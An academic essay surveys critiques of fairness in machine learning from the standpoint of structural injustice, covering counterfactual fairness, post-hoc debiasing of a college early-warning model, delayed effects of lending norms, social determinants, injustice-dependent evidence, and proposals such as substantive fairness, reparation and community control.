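For race, the argument leads to a dilemma. If a researcher changes someone's recorded race but keeps their neighbourhood, schooling and experience of the police, she has changed little more than a label. If she changes all those things as well, it is hard to say how this is still the same person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that the method may require "an incoherent theory" of what race is.

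Résumé experiments hold up fairly well against this criticism, because a researcher can change the name on a résumé and measure how an employer responds. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the usual interpretation, in which the experiment isolates race from everything else. The response to a name counts as racial discrimination because of what the name means to employers.

Defenders of causal models also reply that people classify a baby as a girl long before she chooses a department, so the classification can cause her later treatment even if such treatment also helps define what being a woman means. This reply leaves room for some useful causal questions, such as what would happen if schools encouraged more girls to study mathematics, but it does not justify the idea of race or sex with every social relation removed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would prefer diagrams of the relations that make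 up a group, though they accept that people would still need a moral theory to decide which uses of those relations are wrong.

### Did anyone think norms were enough?

Defenders of fairness research can object that its critics attack a position nobody holds. Dwork and colleagues called their own norm "local". Hoffmann acknowledges that Barocas and Selbst saw data mining as only one of many strategies against discrimination. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues "emphatically reject" the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself.

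This is a good defence of the researchers, but the structural argument is also about what institutions do with their work. Abebe and colleagues describe Goodhart's law, the problem that a measure can lose its value once people treat it as a target. Their example is the four-fifths rule, which began as a way to spot possible discrimination. Some practitioners now enforce it strictly while neglecting other forms of bias.

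The first step of the argument needs narrowing, because the mathematics doesn't confine a comparison to one decision. The bank in the mortgage example could count loans among all residents instead of all applicants, and it would find the gap of 15 percentage points. Selbst and colleagues recommended something similar for courts when they proposed measuring what happens to defendants instead of what a tool recommends. Step 1 therefore describes how institutions usually apply norms, but they could apply them more widely.

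The strong claim, that norms take the place of reform, is harder to assess. Abebe and colleagues worry that equalising college offers between groups could become a substitute for improving schools in poor neighbourhoods. Two of the cases count against this claim. The US transplant network removed race from its kidney formula and then gave patients back the waiting time they had lost. The campaign against selling face recognition to the police continued after Microsoft reached near-equal accuracy. But no one can observe the reforms that other institutions might have attempted without a norm to adopt.

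### Measurement as evidence for reform

Measurement can also help people who want larger changes. Los Angeles had far too little housing for the homeless people it ranked, but Abebe and colleagues note that the mayor's 2016 homelessness strategy benefited from the ranking system, and that more money for low-income housing and homelessness services followed. This does not prove that the data led to the funding, but it shows how a system for rationing help can provide evidence of a shortage.

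Writing a goal precisely enough for a computer can expose a disagreement that an official could leave hidden by promising only to help families in need. Suppose a city has one subsidy to give, which would cut one household's chance of losing its home from 90% to 80%, or another's from 50% to 10%. The city should help the second household if it wants to prevent as many losses as possible, but the first if it wants to protect whoever is worst off. Abebe and colleagues show that two such goals can rank households in exactly opposite orders.

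Pretrial risk scores are precise about what they predict, which has also allowed critics to challenge them. The legal question at a bail hearing is whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone. Some tools instead predict whether a defendant will miss any court date, which often happens because of a lack of transport or confusion about the time. This makes defendants look more dangerous than they are. More than a hundred civil rights organisations have opposed such tools or raised serious concerns about them.

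Mathematics can even be used to show that a problem has no technical solution. After the COMPAS dispute, researchers proved that no better score could satisfy both sides' norms while base rates differed. The remaining options are to change the base rates themselves or what courts do with the scores.

But Abebe and colleagues warn against confusing diagnosis with treatment. Americans have known the extent of mass imprisonment and homelessness for years but have not found the will to end them. A book about welfare algorithms may reach people who would never read one about welfare policy, as Eubanks's did, but focusing on the technology can also make the algorithm a scapegoat for the policy.

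### Algorithms and human decision-makers

Some of the critics' objections apply equally to people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that human decisions are often so ambiguous that the legal system cannot tell whether anyone has discriminated. Algorithms can make discrimination much easier to detect if the law requires their owners to allow it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) adds that an admissions committee's use of proxies is probably harder to observe than an algorithm's, so a transparent algorithm may be less discriminatory. An investigator can test a model by running it twice on the same application with one detail changed, which does not work with a caseworker because they will remember the first version.

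The cases partly support this view. Amsterdam found that its own caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and hospital doctors did little to correct the biased health-care score. But the benefit depends on access, and Northpointe kept its formula secret. Algorithms also work on a larger scale. A prejudiced recruiter affects one employer's applicants, while pymetrics reused people's game results for applications to several employers.

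The comparison is useful to an institution choosing between a person and a model for a particular decision. It doesn't refute the structural argument, because neither the person nor the model would lend to someone who could not afford a deposit and never applied. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that their reasoning also applies to procedures that don't use algorithms.

### What a developer can do

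A developer with the data can check a model for demographic parity in minutes. To apply Kassam and Marino's test, she would have to estimate the model's effects on people it never scores. She would also have to decide how to weigh, for example, fewer people in prison against more victims of crime in the same neighbourhood, because the test does not provide the weights. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 would forbid her to set different cutoffs by race. Kasirzadeh admits that "structural injustice" needs a more precise definition before anyone can balance it against other aims.

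Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, respond to wider complaints that structural injustice is hard to identify, that theories about it lack clear causes, and that it is a political slogan. They reply that social scientists routinely use structural explanations. Lower spending on Black patients may result from doctors' stereotypes, distance from hospitals or distrust of medicine, and researchers can test each possibility. The Tuskegee study, a popular explanation for the distrust, already looks doubtful as a direct cause because too few Black Americans know about it.

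This convincingly answers the charge that the idea is empty, but a developer who understands why spending is unequal may still not know what to do about it. Lin and Chen respond by assigning people different tasks according to their social position. A research funder can pay for work on sickle cell anaemia, for example, while an engineer cannot make up for the missing research by adjusting a model. This division makes the structural standard more practical for institutions. It is less useful to a regulator, who needs a rule that courts can enforce, and the four-fifths rule at least provides a number.

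Lenders might also object that the caution Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach recommend would leave them unable to decide anything. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that quick decisions have little value if they entrench injustice, and that a cautious lender can still act. It could approve more loans for disadvantaged applicants now and revise its rule as it learns more. This works for a lender that can afford some extra defaults, but it helps less in a hospital with a fixed number of places, where giving one patient the benefit of the doubt means turning another away.

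### Refusing a system

Some critics conclude that certain systems should not exist. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) discusses refusal "from below", which ranges from individuals who stop using a system to campaigns to have it abandoned. Repairing the system will not satisfy people who object to having it at all. Abebe and colleagues credit Nabil Hassein with being the first to say publicly that making face recognition equally accurate across races differs from restricting its use by police. In his view, even a perfect system would amplify oppression.

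Refusal avoids a mistake that earlier opponents of surveillance made. Around 2009, Kevin Haggerty observed that people who campaigned against CCTV by saying it didn't work were encouraging its supporters to build cameras that did. A campaign based only on unequal error rates runs the same risk. Refusal can also redirect research. In 1979, Donald Campbell urged people who study public programmes to stop evaluating students and welfare recipients and instead evaluate the policies meant to help them. Amsterdam's Participation Council made a similar complaint about Smart Check.

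The main drawback of refusal is that someone may still have to make the decision. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured. If hospitals had given up risk scores in 2019, they would have lost a tool that, with a better label, could nearly double the Black share of patients selected for extra care. Abebe and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which software can't detect perfectly but which platforms may still have a duty to try to detect.

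Refusal is therefore most convincing when the activity itself does the harm. A city that bans police face recognition, for example, does not have to find another way to identify everyone in a crowd. Refusal is least convincing when a system distributes something scarce that people need, such as kidneys, because abandoning the system does not increase the supply.

### The version that survives

The modest claim holds up best, and Kasirzadeh comes closest to it when she calls structural and distributive justice "complements to each other, not competitors". The claim is about what an institution may conclude from passing a test, so it doesn't depend on whether researchers ever thought such tests were enough. One can accept it and still use measurements to argue for reform, or prefer a model to a biased caseworker. Kassam and Marino's hiring algorithm supports it better than Mandy's loan does,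 because in the hiring case every prediction is correct and the company's racism still determines who gets hired.

The other versions need more controversial premises. Kassam and Marino's full theory may require different thresholds for different races, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's depends on a disputed account of what race and sex are. The strong claim would need evidence that institutions would have attempted deeper reforms if they had not adopted fairness norms.

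## Attempts to extend fairness methods to structural causes

Many institutions buy their models from vendors and cannot see or change how they work. If such a model treats groups differently, the buyer can often only adjust the scores it produces. This is the narrowest kind of repair, and *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well it works. Other researchers have looked beyond the scores and studied how a decision affects people later, where those people live, why the evidence is predictive, and whether the decision could do less harm.

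### Adjusting a vendor's scores

Colleges use early warning systems to predict which new students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer help. McConvey and colleagues studied this practice at a public college in Ontario, using 168,550 student records. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a similar one and treated it as a black box, applying six published debiasing methods to its output. They checked the results on the held-out records of 42,138 students.

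The model wrongly flags some students who go on to finish, which uses up an adviser's time and can make the student feel unwelcome. It also misses some who are struggling, so nobody calls them. In the table, "struggling" means the student later failed, withdrew or transferred. The two methods left out of the table changed almost nothing on this comparison.

| | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
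|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| GetFair | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Reject Option | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias Mitigation | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

GetFair looks for a better single threshold for everyone. It narrowed the gap in flags, but only by missing more struggling domestic students.

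In borderline cases, Reject Option predicts success for students in the group it treats as disadvantaged and flags everyone else. Bias Mitigation changes a prediction when a second model suggests that the student's group affected it. As the researchers had set them up, both methods treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both methods widened this gap.

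Bias Mitigation took 706 international students off the advisers' list, nearly half of the international students on it. Based on the published error rates, roughly 580 of them were struggling, and they lost the chance of help. McConvey and colleagues describe the two methods as favouring an already advantaged group, but the methods did so only in the sense that more of its members were predicted to succeed. It is hard to say which group a disparity favours when a prediction of failure leads to a call from an adviser.

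Redefining disadvantage helped only partly. When the researchers set the methods to favour the group with fewer predictions of success, Reject Option narrowed the gap from 16 percentage points to 8.6, but it then missed 50% of struggling domestic students. Bias Mitigation changed nothing, because its procedure assumed that the group needing correction was a minority.

McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make an institution's dashboard look fairer while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. In their clearest example, they used a method called Modification with Bias Scores to equalise how often the model correctly identified successful women and men. The gap fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but only because the method predicted success for nearly everyone. It missed 84% of struggling women,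 up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%.

Group-balanced thresholds missed few struggling students because they flagged about half the college, more than the 8% to 25% its advisers could handle. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

Most methods worked badly for students whose gender was unknown, a category that included non-binary students. The test included only 42 of them, 18 of whom succeeded. Reject Option raised the share of these 18 whom the model recognised as successful from 67% to 72%, an improvement of one student.

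The exact rates come from a replica, and the vendor's model may behave differently. Some of the failures also came from crude settings, which a college could change if it knew its students. But even with a better adjustment method, the college could not alter the model's inputs, label or training data without a contract that lets it audit and retrain the model. It would also need enough advisers to act on the flags, and the programmer who adjusts the scores can supply neither the contract nor the advisers.

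### What happens after the decision

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that a fairness norm can harm the group it should protect. Their main example is lending. A borrower who repays a loan gets a better credit score, and one who defaults gets a worse one. If a borrower repays with probability r, gains c points by repaying and loses d points by defaulting, the expected change in score is:

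r × c − (1 − r) × d

The change in the group's average score is the sum of these changes across everyone who gets a loan, divided by the number of people in the group.

Suppose, with invented figures, that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank is more cautious. A default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, so it breaks even at 80%. Group A has 100 members:

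| Score | Members of Group A | Chance of repaying | Expected change with a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 90% | +52.5 |
| Middle | 20 | 70% | +7.5 |
| Low | 70 | 50% | −37.5 |

Group B has 1,000 members, 600 of them with high scores, and its members have the same chances of repayment at each score as Group A's. A bank that simply maximises profit lends only to high scorers, who make up 10% of Group A and 60% of Group B. Group A's average score rises by 5.25 points.

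Demographic parity requires equal lending rates. Because Group B is so much larger, the bank does best by keeping its rate there at 60% and raising Group A's rate to match. It now lends to 30 of Group A's low scorers as well as everyone above them, and the group's average falls by 4.5 points. (If the groups were the same size, the bank would instead meet the norm mainly by cutting its lending to Group B.)

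The best rate for Group A is 30%, which covers the high and middle scorers and raises the average by 6.75 points. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores within a limit on lost profit. In this example, that policy would cost the bank about 3% of its profit.

Demographic parity does not always do harm. In a simulation with US credit data from 2003, equal lending rates harmed the Black group when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. Demographic parity is also more likely to help if the scores underestimate the disadvantaged group. If Group A's low scorers actually repaid 70% of the time, equal rates would raise the group's average score by 9 points.

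Counting later effects can strengthen the case for a fairer policy. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lending to applicants who return for another loan. A first loan to someone just below the bank's break-even point loses the bank little, and the borrower becomes a better customer after repaying. In one simulation, the bank weighed profit against reducing refusals in the group that suffered most from them. Whenever fairness had less than about 19% of the weight, a fairer policy would later have been at least as good for both the bank and Black applicants, and better for one of them. At that weight, the bank lowered the score it required of Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and kept the requirement for white applicants the same.

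This result depends on the fairness norm. When the bank tried to equalise the two groups' refusal rates, it also turned away more white applicants, and its later losses were lowest if it ignored fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging a policy by its later accuracy. If the bank lends to people who then default, their scores drop, which makes them easier to reject correctly. The bank's predictions therefore improve even though the borrowers are worse off.

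Both studies follow applicants through only one round of changes, and a credit score is a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. To use either approach, a bank would need to know how loans affect people it normally refuses, which it can find out only by lending to some of them. It might also need a separate threshold for each race, which the law may forbid. A developer cannot decide how much profit the bank should give up.

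### Measuring places as well as people

These lending models start from unequal credit scores without asking where the inequality came from. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) want fairness researchers to measure "social determinants", the conditions around people that shape their chances. A social determinant must meet three conditions:

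- It describes a setting that people share, such as a neighbourhood or a school, and not an individual.
- It varies largely because of social forces such as public investment.
- If it is an average over a group of people, the boundary of the group does not depend on those people's characteristics.

School funding in a postcode area meets all three conditions. An applicant's race fails the first. The postcode fails the second because it is only a label, and a city can improve an area's schools or air but not its postcode. The racial make-up of the districts that US officials once mapped for lenders fails the third because the officials drew the boundaries partly by race.

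Fairness research has mostly left out structural variables such as neighbourhood conditions. Several popular test datasets contain no addresses, so researchers who use them cannot see that two Black women may face quite different conditions in different neighbourhoods. Most causal models also assume that changing one person's circumstances affects nobody else, but raising the incomes of many residents changes the neighbourhood for everyone in it.

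Tang and colleagues argue that a remedy based only on race can create new structural injustice. Their model of college admissions assumes that minority applicants are more concentrated in a poor region and that, within each region, applicants' preparation does not depend on race.

| | Applicants | Well prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 60 | 12 |
| Minority, rich region | 40 | 20 |
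| Majority, poor region | 40 | 8 |
| Majority, rich region | 160 | 80 |

The college gives its 120 places to the 120 well-prepared applicants, admitting 32% of minority applicants and 44% of majority applicants. To reach demographic parity at 40%, it has to move eight places from majority to minority applicants. It could take them from the eight majority students admitted from the poor region and give them to minority applicants in the rich region. This would satisfy the norm but reduce admissions from the poor region from 20 to 12.

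The assumption that race stops mattering once the region is known simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful in practice. Employers and judges can treat Black and white people from the same neighbourhood differently, and an audit that compared only neighbourhoods could miss this. Social determinants are therefore more useful alongside race and gender than in place of them.

Some of the data already exist, such as the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks US neighbourhoods by social and economic disadvantage. If privacy rules allowed, a hospital could link the index to patients' addresses and check whether people in deprived areas were missing out on care. Tang and colleagues apply their approach to breast cancer screening in a US health system. But developers have no authority to fix some of the causes they might find, such as patients living too far from a clinic.

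### Evidence that depends on injustice

Some evidence predicts well only because society is unjust. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) argue that this should limit how institutions use such evidence. They compare two imaginary systems that tell police where to send patrols. One forecasts crime from past records. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches the footage for suspects.

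Both systems send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and a lack of investment have led to more violent crime. Innocent residents there therefore face a higher risk of wrongful stops under either system. Yet the forecasts seem less fair, and Loi and colleagues think they would still seem so if the police adjusted the two systems to have equal false positive rates. To explain the difference, they propose a test for any evidence E about an outcome O:

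1. Identify the mechanism that makes E relevant to O.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice.
4. Ask whether E would still be evidence for O in that world. If it would, E passes.

Past crime in a segregated neighbourhood predicts future crime partly because segregation led to worse schools, fewer jobs and more poverty. Without that history the link would weaken or disappear, so forecasts based on it fail the test. Camera footage of an attacker passes because a camera would still record the attacker in a just society. Some forecasts also pass, such as those of pickpocketing at busy railway stations, which would attract pickpockets in any society.

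Evidence that fails the test can still be useful. Loi and colleagues advise caution in using it to punish people, but see the underlying injustice as an extra reason to use it to help them. For example, a city could respond to a crime forecast with better street lighting. Unstable housing may predict that a drug will not work because patients have nowhere to store it or can't get to appointments. This evidence fails the test, so the hospital should offer practical help instead of withholding the drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective in the body, the evidence passes, even if poverty has made diabetes more common among some groups.

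By this standard, much of the information in risk scores such as COMPAS is a questionable basis for detention, because the link between reoffending and a person's address, job or past arrests may depend on injustice. A threat the defendant made during the crime, or a stated plan to flee, would meet the standard.

Loi and colleagues' test avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to counterfactual fairness because it changes the unjust process, which does not require imagining the same person with a different race.

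Nobody has observed a world without segregation, but Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence about what it would be like is enough. Witnesses would surely still recognise suspects in a just society, while postcodes would probably be much less useful for predicting who repays a loan. This works for clear cases, but criminal records are harder. Loi and colleagues think such records might lose their predictive value in a just society, since poverty can push people to reoffend and biased policing affects who has a record. But some of that value would probably remain, because people would still differ in how likely they were to commit crimes. The test gives a yes-or-no answer to what is often a question of degree, and advice to be cautious does not help a judge decide how much weight to give the evidence.

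To apply the test, a developer would need to know why each input predicts the outcome, which cannot be determined from a model's accuracy. People would also have to agree on which social arrangements are unjust. Loi and colleagues rely on examples and do not try the test on a working system.

### Changing the decision

Ben Green, who discussed how to escape the impossibility results, thinks reform should not start with the algorithm. He calls the usual practice of judging a system by its inputs and outputs at a single decision "formal algorithmic fairness". His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", also considers the inequality that precedes the decision and the harm that follows it. He applies its three steps to bail.

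The first step is to diagnose the inequality. Green attributes the higher recorded reoffending rate of Black defendants not only to biased records but also to past and present discrimination. Detention adds to their disadvantage by taking away their freedom, making conviction more likely and making it harder to find work later. Even a perfectly accurate risk score would therefore lead courts to detain a larger share of Black defendants and deepen the original injustice.

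The second step is to look for reforms before or after the decision. Before it, better access to education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce crime, and legislators can repeal laws that criminalise minor conduct. After it, courts can detain fewer people or respond to high risk with practical support. Green cites US jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

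Green does not ask whether an algorithm would help until the third step. An algorithm might identify defendants who need support, or find old criminal records that the state should clear, as several states already do.

Suppose a court detains 45 of every 100 Black defendants and 24 of every 100 white defendants. It then stops detaining people for minor offences, which cuts detention by two-thirds in each group, to 15 and 8. The Black rate is still nearly twice the white rate, so a test based on the ratio would show no improvement. But the gap has fallen from 21 percentage points to 7, and far fewer people of either race are in jail.

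The impossibility results still apply as long as base rates differ. Reforms before the decision could eventually make the base rates equal, but this might take generations, whereas reforms after the decision could reduce the harm of violating a fairness norm much sooner. But Green's evidence on reoffending mostly concerns less serious charges, so it is a weak guide to what courts should do with people accused of violence.

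Green acknowledges that his approach is a set of questions, not a detailed plan. People who deny that the original inequality is unjust will stop at the first step, and some of the reforms are unlikely to pass soon. Developers also have less influence over bail than legislators, prosecutors and judges. They can publish evidence against detention or refuse to build a tool, but they can't change who is eligible for release.

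### Reparation

Some scholars want algorithms to help make up for past wrongs. In 2021, Jenny Davis and colleagues proposed "algorithmic reparation", in which designers would use algorithms to identify and undo harm to marginalised groups, rather than aim to treat every group alike. US discrimination law would often forbid doing this by setting separate thresholds for each race.

Restoring lost waiting time to Black kidney patients comes close to reparation in practice, but few institutions could calculate what they owe so exactly. A bank has no comparable record of what an applicant's family lost to segregation. Wider reparation would therefore require political agreement on who owes what to whom.

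### Control by the people affected

McConvey and colleagues suggest that colleges set up student advisory boards with the authority to decide which fairness norm to apply and whether to use a particular adjustment. Students could also choose their own identity categories, so that "unknown" would no longer cover everyone who is neither male nor female. Green would let communities decide whether an institution should use an algorithm at all.

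Consultation gives people less power than this. Amsterdam's Participation Council and the public comments on the kidney policy both led to some changes, but officials still made the final decisions.

A board with real power would still have to settle conflicts among students. Students who are doing well may want fewer needless calls, while struggling students need the college to overlook fewer of them. The board would also need to understand the model well enough to judge the options, and the vendor's contract may prevent that. Only the college can give students this authority, and it would have to negotiate access to the model before signing the contract.
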